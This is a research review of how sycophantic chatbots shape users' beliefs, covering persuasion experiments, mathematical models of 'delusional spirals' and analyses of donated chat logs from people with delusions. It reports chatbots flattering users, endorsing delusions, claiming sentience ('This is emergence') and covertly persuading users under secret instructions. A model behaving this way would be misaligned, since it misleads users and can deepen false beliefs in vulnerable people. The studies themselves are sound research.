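Participants may also have allowed for the chatbot's bias, as the informed user does in the formal models. Sycophancy would then mislead people only when it exceeded the level they were used to. As this account predicts, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment did not assign how often people used AI.

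Other evidence suggests that people are poor at spotting sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and the effects in one of the imagined disputes were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the novices who solved problems with both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one could not tell them apart. People might still be somewhat skeptical of everything a chatbot tells them, which would protect them from the usual amount of flattery but not from an unusually sycophantic model.

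### Which chatbot people go back to

Users who prefer agreeable replies will ask for more of them, and their ratings can carry that preference into training. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. They were also 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had made them less willing to repair a relationship.

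Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) found a similar preference in an experiment with 438 people, described in Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each participant discussed a relationship problem that was on their mind with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was about as appealing and enjoyable as the validating one, and had much the same effect on depth of thought.

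These outcomes concern engagement, and people can feel they have learned something without their views becoming more accurate. Hall and Hart's result is still relevant to the feedback loop because longer, more reasoned messages give a chatbot more to respond to than a bare opinion does.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, and were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful. But people seem to want only so much sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default. The two results could be compatible if default chatbots already agree with people about as much as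 people like, though one experiment covered personal troubles and the other mostly economic decisions.

### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can also change beliefs by disagreeing with them. The best-known evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

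The result has held up in later trials. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine experiments in which such dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A 2025 follow-up by Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human.

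This is encouraging for the conversation loop because it shows that beliefs reputed to resist evidence can respond to it when a reply addresses the believer's own reasons. But many people still believed after the fall of a fifth, and the chatbots had instructions to rebut the theory. Someone who brings the same theory to a chatbot at home may never ask for a rebuttal, and may get a more agreeable reply.

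Chatbots also don't have to be right to persuade people, since they can evidently move them toward either side of a policy question. Velez and colleagues had chatbots argue both for and against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. In a single conversation, the chatbots moved supporters toward opposition by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents toward support by 0.22.

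### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

That single conversation was part of a longer experiment on what happens when people don't ask to be persuaded. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service that ran DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, in which the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks.

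One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imagined referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the first figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign might have had no effect on the vote.

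One reason is that few people received much of the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. Adjusting for who received an argument raised the estimate only to 0.068, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

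The tenfold difference between the open and covert effects cannot be attributed to openness alone. The open conversation kept to basic income, with a median of 212 words in sentences naming it, compared with 54 in each covert conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect minutes later, whereas a covert hint might have been weeks old. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.06 when the window was widened to a week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these last two figures as causal, but they are what one would expect if small effects fade quickly.

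Being open clearly reduced trust. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chatbot that discussed autumn with them, but it still changed their minds. Rathje and colleagues' questioning chatbots also moderated people's views, even though people found them highly biased. Seeing that a chatbot is pushing people in some direction evidently does not stop it from influencing them, at least in the short term.

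The covert campaign experiment is better evidence about attempts to steer a whole population than about the conversation loop, in which one person keeps returning to the same worry. The chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a chance to bring up a topic that most users rarely discuss, and then argue against them. With a sycophantic chatbot, the woman who is worried about the flu shot raises the subject herself, and may do so every day.

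### Does the effect build up?

Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated agreement directly. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot held twelve conversations over three weeks, each about a personal matter such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

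Participants' certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, rather than rising as it should have if agreement reinforced itself. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot also did not significantly reduce intellectual humility or lead people to rate themselves further above average. The self-rating result differs from what Rathje and colleagues found, perhaps because they measured self-ratings after a brief political conversation and compared different chatbots.

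The feeling of being understood by the chatbot did grow, and it grew faster with the sycophantic version. By the end, that version's users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This could affect beliefs later on, because someone who consults friends and relatives less has fewer chances to hear from outside the loop that they are mistaken. Three weeks is too short to tell whether that happens.

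### How strong is one round of the loop?

The strength of the feedback depends on how much a user's belief changes the reply and how much the reply changes the belief. Cheng et al. and Velez et al. decided in advance whether the chatbot would agree or argue, so their results show only how much replies change beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann let the default chatbot respond to each person's leaning, as it would in ordinary use, so their figures can be used to roughly estimate the feedback over a complete round, from belief to reply and back to belief.

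Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the default chatbot, the gap was 0.81, or about 79% of its original size. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, about 97% of the gap remained, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If an error shrank at these same rates in every round of chat, it would halve in three rounds with the default chatbot and in more than twenty with the extra-sycophantic one. This estimate is crude, because a difference between two people's decisions is not the same as an error, and most of the thirty tasks had no single correct answer.

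The strength would differ for other replies. A chatbot that argues against the user's view, as in the conspiracy experiments, pushes it further below 1. One that supplies facts only on the user's side can push it above 1, since participants in Rathje and colleagues' study who talked to such a chatbot came away more extreme than people who had talked about pets. The same model can do either, depending on its instructions and what the user asks.

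Multiplying a one-round result doesn't give a reliable long-run forecast, and another of Velez and colleagues' experiments shows why. Before the main study, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. Suppose every such conversation had the same effect and faded at the same rate. Someone who had one every three weeks would settle at a believable 2.5 times the effect of a single conversation, but someone who had one every day would settle at an absurd 40 times or so, which is about seven standard deviations.

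Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but only repeated measurement can show how much less. The two long experiments provide part of this evidence, but neither followed a single belief through many rounds of agreement. In one, the chatbot argued against its users on a subject they seldom raised. In the other, users chose a topic for each session from a list of sixteen.

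## The closed conversation: when repeated exchanges end in a false belief

Suppose the woman with doubts about the flu shot hears about vaccines only from her chatbot. Researchers use mathematical models to study where a hundred rounds of the conversation loop would lead her. In these models, they can specify exactly how the user reasons, exclude every other influence, and rerun the conversation thousands of times.

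### Examples drawn from the user's own idea

The simplest result is a proof by Batista and Griffiths. In their model, a user assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one of them, picking each with the probability she gives it, so if she thinks there is a 20% chance that a vaccine is dangerous, she voices that view 20% of the time. The chatbot replies with an example of what one would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. She mistakes the example for an ordinary observation of the world and updates her probabilities using Bayes' rule.

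Let q(h) be her current probability for hypothesis h, and let p(d | h) be the probability of example d if h is true. The chatbot draws its example from whichever hypothesis she voiced, so her overall chance of seeing d is

m(d) = the sum of q(h) × p(d | h) over all hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives her new probability for h:

new q(h) = q(h) × p(d | h) / m(d)

Her average new probability is this expression multiplied by m(d) and summed over all the examples she might see. The two m(d) terms cancel, which leaves q(h) times the sum of p(d | h) over all examples. That sum is 1 because some example has to appear, so her average new probability is q(h), the same as before.

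Suppose 3/5 of the examples drawn from "dangerous" are frightening, compared with 2/5 of those drawn from "safe". A woman who starts with a 20% belief that the vaccine is dangerous sees a frightening example 44% of the time, which raises her belief to 27.3%, and a reassuring one 56% of the time, which lowers it to 14.3%. Her average belief is still 20%. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the real world and the vaccine were safe, frightening ones would appear only 40% of the time and her average belief would fall to 19.5%, a small step toward the truth that adds up over many rounds.

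Each example raises or lowers an individual user's belief that the vaccine is dangerous, and as long as the two hypotheses predict different examples, that belief can settle only at 0% or 100%. If each user redraws her hypothesis from her current beliefs every round, the average across users stays at 20% however long the conversation lasts, so one user in five ends up certain that the vaccine is dangerous and the other four end up certain that it is safe. In general, a user's chance of ending up certain of a hypothesis equals the probability she gave it at the start, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

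A user who picks one hypothesis at the start and sticks to it also grows certain of it, because all her examples come from it. In the number game from Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 8-10-12 fits both the guess "even numbers going up by two" and the true rule. But the true rule allows many more sequences, so 8-10-12 is less likely under the true rule and is stronger evidence for the narrower, wrong guess.

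If the chatbot is unbiased, however, Batista and Griffiths show that the user approaches certainty in whichever of her hypotheses makes the real examples least surprising on average, which is the true hypothesis if it is among them.

The exact match between starting probability and final outcome depends on how she chooses which view to voice. If users always voiced the view they thought likelier, then with the numbers above, only about 12% of those who started at 20% would end up certain of danger. Every user would still end up certain of one view or the other, although the chatbot had never given them any information about vaccines.

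### A hundred rounds of flattery

Batista and Griffiths's chatbot never reports on the world, whereas a real one does so at least some of the time. Chandra and colleagues model a mixture. The vaccine in their model is safe, the user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, "dangerous" or "safe", with probabilities that match her current beliefs.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two facts. Each points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
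3. With probability π, the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply, meaning the one that will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

π is the *sycophancy rate*. The chatbot is not told whether the vaccine is safe and is not programmed to convince her either way, so any lasting false belief comes from the repetition. Chandra and colleagues compare a lying chatbot, which can invent a fact in a sycophantic reply, with a factual one, which can only choose between the two true facts it has found. They count a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point in its 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

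Each reply multiplies or divides a naive user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, she needs twelve more confirmations of the falsehood than of the truth. If the chatbot flatters her every time and she keeps voicing the false view, that takes twelve messages. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

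The four pairings of chatbot and user gave these results, where the baseline is the rate with a chatbot that is never sycophantic:

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Lying chatbot | Spirals rise from near 0% at π = 0 to 50% at π = 1, and exceed the baseline from π = 0.1 | Spirals are far rarer, exceed the baseline from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and decline from 0.6 |
| Factual chatbot | Spirals are rarer than with the lying chatbot, but exceed the baseline from π = 0.1 and rise with π | Spirals are rarer than for naive users, but exceed the baseline from π = 0.2 and rise with π |

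Chandra and colleagues published most of the rates only as graphs. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the axis stops at 1.5% for informed users and at 60% for naive users. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model with the lying chatbot and 50 rounds instead of 100. In this version, 44.5% of naive users spiralled at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1, while the rate for informed users stayed below 0.2% throughout.

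The figure is 50% because a chatbot that always flatters gives the user no information about the vaccine, so a user who starts undecided is as likely to end up certain of one view as of the other. Chandra and colleagues write that the first opinion she voices determines which view she ends up with. But calculating from their rules, the first opinion matches the final one only about three quarters of the time. The other users change sides before becoming certain.

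Some of these spirals would happen even without flattery, because the chatbot makes things up. To separate the two causes, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of what the user says. It produced spirals too, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every π above zero. At π = 1, the random chatbot's answers move a naive user's belief back and forth as if by coin flips. The chance of falling twelve flips behind at some point in 100 rounds is about 23%, less than half the rate with flattery.

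### Why knowing about flattery is not enough

The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for the value of π. She starts by assuming that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and after every reply she revises her beliefs about both π and the vaccine. A frightening reply could now mean that the vaccine is dangerous or that the chatbot is telling her what she wants to hear.

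If she knew that π was 0.5, she could discount the replies by the right amount. After she voiced a worry, a lying chatbot would give a frightening reply 80% of the time if the vaccine were dangerous and 70% of the time if it were safe. Each agreeing reply would therefore multiply her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by only 8/7, or about 1.14, and she would need 35 in a row to go from 50% to 99% confidence. A reassuring reply would still multiply her odds that the vaccine is safe by 1.5, because flattery could not have produced it.

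But she has to estimate π from the same replies. Suppose the vaccine is safe and she voices a worry. A lying chatbot that flatters half the time will frighten her in 70% of its replies. An impartial chatbot would frighten her in 60% of its replies if the vaccine were dangerous. Those rates are hard to tell apart in a short conversation. She could learn more by voicing the opposite view, because the flatterer would reassure her 80% of the time, while an impartial chatbot would reassure her only 40% of the time if the vaccine were dangerous. But as she becomes more worried, she voices that view less often, so she gets less of the evidence that would expose the flattery.

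At high values of π, an informed user can detect the lying chatbot's sycophancy because it almost never contradicts her. She stops listening, so her rate of spirals falls. The factual chatbot's sycophancy is harder to detect because it can't always find a fact that suits her. If she is worried but the vaccine is safe, both of its facts will be reassuring 36% of the time, and it will have to contradict her even at π = 1. The other 64% of its replies will be frightening, close to the 60% she would get from an impartial chatbot if the vaccine were dangerous. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why the factual chatbot causes more spirals than the lying one among informed users. The chosen facts also carry some information. Even if she knew that π was 1, a frightening fact should multiply her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by about 1.3, so she has good reason to keep listening.

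Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result published by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts 60 people instead of only the 30 who are guilty. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, as the average also stays fixed in Batista and Griffiths's proof. The prosecutor changes only how often the judge's belief is strong enough to convict.

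A standard result about Bayesian updating limits the harm this can do to a user who understands her source. Someone who starts at even odds and has an accurate model of where her evidence comes from has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to her average risk over all the values of π she considers possible, and her risk at a particular value may be higher. The limit explains why her spirals are so rare. They are the occasional errors made by anyone who treats 99% as certain, and sycophancy makes them somewhat more frequent. The naive user lacks this protection because she is wrong about how the chatbot chooses its replies. The phrase "even ideal Bayesians" in the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper therefore covers two very different levels of risk.

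Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates still matter when a billion people use chatbots. When π is high, an informed user who talks to the lying chatbot is cautious enough to avoid the false belief, but stays near 50% and never learns that the vaccine is safe.

Konigsberg studied what happens when the user then talks for ten rounds with someone who takes her for an ordinary honest source. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, the listener's average belief in the truth ended 11.4 percentage points lower if the user was naive, and 9.8 points lower if she was informed, than when the chatbot was impartial. Konigsberg concludes that informed users pass on a hidden bias because their moderate opinions sound reasonable. A simpler explanation is that the listener mostly loses information. Half the naive users become sure of the truth and half of the falsehood, while the informed users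 remain undecided, so both groups average about 50% belief in the truth and have equally little information about it to pass on.

### How much flattery makes a false belief stick

Chandra and colleagues count everyone who ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, including people who would later recover. Whether a naive user would stay that confident depends on which way her belief tends to move once she is nearly certain. The following derivation uses only their model's rules but is not in their paper.

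Let p be her belief in the truth. In a sycophantic round, the lying chatbot supports the truth only if she has just voiced it, which happens with probability p. In an impartial round it supports the truth with probability 0.6. The overall chance of a reply that supports the truth is therefore πp + 0.6(1 − π). Each reply moves the logarithm of her odds up or down by one step of the same size, so the average movement, or *drift*, is the chance of a step up minus the chance of a step down:

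drift = π(2p − 1) + 0.2(1 − π)

The π(2p − 1) term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans, while the 0.2(1 − π) term always pushes her toward the truth. When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, p is close to 0 and the drift is about 0.2 − 1.2π. If π is greater than 1/6, this drift is negative and she moves deeper into the false belief, which makes false certainty an attracting fixed point. If π is less than 1/6, more than five sixths of the replies are impartial, and they eventually bring her back.

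In the worked example at the start, partial mirroring only slowed a user's progress toward the truth, because a reply that repeated her own figure left her figure unchanged. Here, she counts every agreeing reply as new evidence and becomes more confident each time.

The factual chatbot must be more sycophantic for repeated exchanges to end in a false belief. If she voices the falsehood in a sycophantic round, the chatbot must still support the truth when both its facts do, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, the chance that a reply supports the truth is 0.36π + 0.6(1 − π), which is less than one half only if π is greater than 5/12, or about 42%.

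Two facts are a small choice, however. With k facts to choose from, the chance that all of them support the truth is 0.6ᵏ, and the threshold becomes

π > 0.1 / (0.6 − 0.6ᵏ)

With only one fact, the chatbot has nothing to choose between, and false certainty never attracts the user's belief. The threshold is 42% with two facts, 26% with three and 19% with five, and it approaches 1/6 as the number grows. On a subject like vaccines, where a chatbot can find hundreds of true stories supporting each side, a ban on lying would barely raise the threshold. The simulations with two facts therefore make such a ban look more effective than it would be there.

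Above the threshold, the drift is zero at a certain level of belief in the truth. Users below that level tend to move toward the falsehood, and users above it tend to move toward the truth. The table gives this tipping point and the share of naive users starting at 50% who would become permanently certain of the falsehood if the conversation never stopped. All the figures follow from the model's rules, with two facts per round.

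| Sycophancy rate | Lying: tipping point | Lying: end in falsehood | Factual: tipping point | Factual: end in falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0% | none | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 5% | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 44% | 24% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 29% | 15% |

The 44% for a lying chatbot at π = 0.8 is close to the 44.5% in Konigsberg's simulation, which suggests that at high sycophancy rates nearly everyone who reaches 99% stays there.

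At π = 0.1 the spirals are temporary. In an endless conversation with the lying chatbot, about 3% of naive users would become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, roughly four times the rate with an impartial chatbot, but all of them would eventually recover. Returning from 99% confidence to even odds would take more than 120 further rounds on average, longer than the whole conversation that Chandra and colleagues simulated. A user who cancels her vaccination in the meantime would not benefit from recovering later.

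Nobody knows which side of these thresholds real chatbots fall on. Chandra and colleagues cite 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate of π. That range comes from SycEval, where models abandoned a right answer in only 14.7% of cases, just under 1/6. But π represents how often a chatbot slants its reply to suit an opinion, and neither figure measures that.

### A belief with two resting places

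In Chandra and colleagues' model, evidence only accumulates, so a user drifting toward a falsehood gets ever closer to 100% confidence in it. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* describes a user whose confidence also fades. Its model treats belief as changing continuously instead of in rounds, and tracks H, the log-odds of the false view against the true one. H is 0 when the user is undecided, positive when she leans toward the falsehood, and negative when she leans toward the truth.

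Left alone, the user switches back and forth between the two views at a rate r in each direction, which gradually returns her to 50%. In terms of log-odds, this pull equals 2r sinh H, where sinh H, the hyperbolic sine, is half of eᴴ − e⁻ᴴ. It is close to H when H is small and grows exponentially when H is large, so strong convictions fade fastest. The chatbot pushes the other way with a strength of aH, where *a* is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes being flattered. Together they give

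dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

Near H = 0, the right-hand side is approximately (a − 2r)H. If *a* is less than 2r, any small leaning shrinks and the user has one resting belief, at 50%. If *a* is greater than 2r, a small leaning grows until fading balances the growth. The undecided state is still a fixed point, but it is now unstable, and a new resting belief appears on each side of it, one false and one true. Mathematicians call this change a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph.

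With *r* = 0.5, the tipping point is *a* = 1. Just past it, at *a* = 1.1, the user settles at only 68% confidence in one view or the other. At *a* = 2 she settles at about 90%, and reaching 99% would take an *a* close to 11. In this model, therefore, crossing the tipping point makes a false belief self-sustaining but not necessarily extreme. Below the tipping point the user doesn't find the truth either, because she has no tendency to favour it and her only information is her own opinion echoed back.

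If she is naturally inclined toward one view, she switches toward the falsehood and toward the truth at different rates, and the model is no longer symmetric. It can then have two resting beliefs only if *a* exceeds twice the square root of the product of the two rates and the bias is not too strong. An initial inclination toward the falsehood makes the false state more stable and the true one less stable.

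Evidence comes from internet sources that the chatbot finds and cites. It enters the model as a term kμ subtracted from dH/dt, where μ is how strongly the sources support the truth and k is how much weight the user gives them. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, calculation shows that the false resting belief disappears once kμ exceeds about 0.90. At kμ = 0.5, more than half the required strength, the user's confidence in the falsehood has fallen only from 90% to 87%, and at the threshold it is still 79%. Someone who presented good evidence might therefore see almost no change and give up just before it worked. With slightly more evidence, the false resting belief disappears and her confidence in the falsehood falls to about 8%. If the evidence later stops, she stays on the true side, with her confidence in the falsehood at about 10%.

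All this assumes that the sources are independent of what the user believes. A factual sycophant picks sources that suit the user, so in the model μ changes in proportion to −H. The evidence term then becomes a second echo and adds to *a*. Even a user who is indifferent to flattery, with *a* close to zero, can fall into the trap if she trusts the chatbot's citations enough and they are selected to match her views. Chandra and colleagues likewise found that informed users remain vulnerable to selected truths.

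Sources also vary in quality, which the model represents as random noise. If a user is undecided and her *a* is well above the tipping point, this noise can determine which view she settles on. In one set of 50 simulated users who all started close to 50%, some settled on the false view and others on the true one.

### Other people, other questions

Everything so far concerns one user with one chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), by the same researchers as the continuous model, simulates a social network in which everyone talks to a chatbot and is also drawn toward their neighbours' opinions. Without informed people, the whole network stays in the false state. When a few of the best-connected members become informed "teachers", they pull the average opinion past a tipping point, and it leaves the false state. However, the model assumes that the teachers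 ignore everyone else and that their confidence in the truth grows at a constant rate without limit. These assumptions all but guarantee that the teachers eventually succeed, so the model is most useful for studying how long that takes.

These models also keep the chatbot's sycophancy constant. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher (2026) in which sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction. This feedback makes delusional spirals develop faster, and a chatbot that wasn't sycophantic at first can become so.

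A more basic limitation is that Chandra and colleagues' model treats belief as a single yes-or-no question, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out. A real delusion may be a whole story to which the chatbot or the user adds new claims. The headline's "formally prove" is too strong, because Chandra and colleagues' results come from simulations. They chose plausible numbers for the simulations rather than fitting them to real conversations, and they report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern.

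The results may depend more on the rule for what the user says than on any of the numbers. In the model, a woman who thinks there is a 20% chance that the vaccine is dangerous says it is safe in 80% of her first messages. An always-flattering chatbot would usually reassure her, and by calculation only about 1% of such users would end up certain of the danger. But people often ask about what worries them, even if they think it unlikely. If all such users voiced their fear every time, fifteen replies would make each of them more than 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous. Whether flattery calms a doubt or turns it into a conviction could depend largely on how often users voice it, and none of the models estimates this from data.

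Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions is a rough test of whether people behave like the naive user. Someone who treated every argument as impartial evidence of equal strength would have leaned further in their original direction after talking to the default chatbot, but on average participants did not. They might have learned more from the opposing arguments because these were new to them, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that opposing arguments were more closely linked to the change than supporting ones.

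Their preferred explanation is that people correct for the sycophancy they expect. In their simple model, users who know how slanted the replies usually are can recover all the information in them. This is more optimistic than Chandra and colleagues' account of the informed user, partly because the chatbot in that account can destroy information as well as slant it. When it always invents whatever suits the user, its replies are the same whether the vaccine is safe or dangerous, so no correction can recover the facts.

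## Evidence from the chat logs of people with delusions

The mathematical models of the conversation loop rest on assumptions about what users say and how chatbots answer. Researchers can now compare these assumptions with real conversations, because people who became delusional while using chatbots, or their families, have donated the chat logs. In psychiatry, a *delusion* is a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. *Psychosis* is a broader state that can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that most involve delusions without the other symptoms. Users typically come to believe that they have uncovered a hidden truth about reality, that the chatbot is conscious or even godlike, or that it loves them back.

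### A shared delusion or an old illness with a new theme

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, proposed that chatbots and users reinforce each other's false beliefs. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. For example, a man whose colleagues go to lunch without him might ask a chatbot whether they are shutting him out. If the chatbot treats his suspicion as reasonable, continued conversation could turn it into paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be strongest in isolated people, who have few others to check their ideas with, and in people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

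Two of the researchers had seen similar cases in British clinics, but the paper describes many aspects of the proposal as speculative. To show that the mechanism could work, the team simulated 300 conversations about the missed lunch, with GPT-4o mini playing both the user and the chatbot. The more paranoid a message from either side was, the more paranoid the other side's next message tended to be. However, the researchers had told the simulated chatbot which personality to adopt, and some of the personalities reinforced paranoia. The simulation is also weak evidence about people, since a language model playing a frightened man may escalate just because the text so far is frightening.

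The rival view is that people incorporate chatbots into delusions they would have had anyway. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients have had delusions about radio and television. The technology shaped what these people believed without necessarily making them ill. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcript full of agreement does not refute this view. Contradicting someone with a delusion often fails, so disagreement from the chatbot might not have helped.

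Under either account, the chatbot will echo the user. The dispute is about whether the echo then changes what the user believes.

### Nineteen donated logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

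After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as endorsing a delusion. Gemini 3 Flash scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code, using the three preceding messages as context. A code counted as present if the message scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement varied widely between codes, falling to 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

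Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of theirs, attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. "This isn't standard AI behavior," one chatbot wrote. "This is emergence." About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

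After either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages at a similar point. Claims of sentience by the chatbot predicted conversations more than 50% longer. Such messages may prolong conversations, which would give the feedback loop more chances to strengthen the user's beliefs. But the cause may run the other way, since people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to declare love.

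### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people to estimate how users and chatbots influence each other. Each message was labeled by whether it endorsed a delusion, and 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages did. In the statistical model, a delusional message from either the user or the chatbot can make later delusional messages more likely, both from the same sender and from the other.

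Each path has a strength and a half-life, the number of turns it takes for half the influence to fade. One delusional message adds this much to the log-odds that a later message will also be delusional:

added log-odds = strength × (1/2)^(n / half-life)

*n* counts only the messages of the party being influenced, so *n* = 1 is that party's next message. The contributions of all earlier delusional messages are added to a baseline that differs between participants. These contributions reset to zero when a new conversation starts.

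To test the rival view, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. This one-way model still allows the user's messages to influence the chatbot's, and each side's earlier messages to influence its later ones. The two-way model fitted significantly better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters (p < 0.001). The chatbot's delusional messages therefore help predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own history.

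The improvement is highly statistically significant partly because the logs contain 180,921 user messages. On average, it raises the probability that the model assigns to each observed label by only about 0.8%, for instance from 70% to 70.6%.

The table gives the estimates for an average participant. The "next message" and "all later messages" columns are calculated from the formula, and the last column gives the average influence that Mehta and colleagues found at any moment in the logs.

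| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Added to next message | Added over all later messages | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

### How a weaker influence can matter more

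Most of the user's influence on the chatbot fades before the chatbot's next message, falling from 5.68 to 1.26 in log-odds. The remaining influence raises the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to 21% for an average participant at the start of a conversation. By the reply after that, it has fallen to 0.28.

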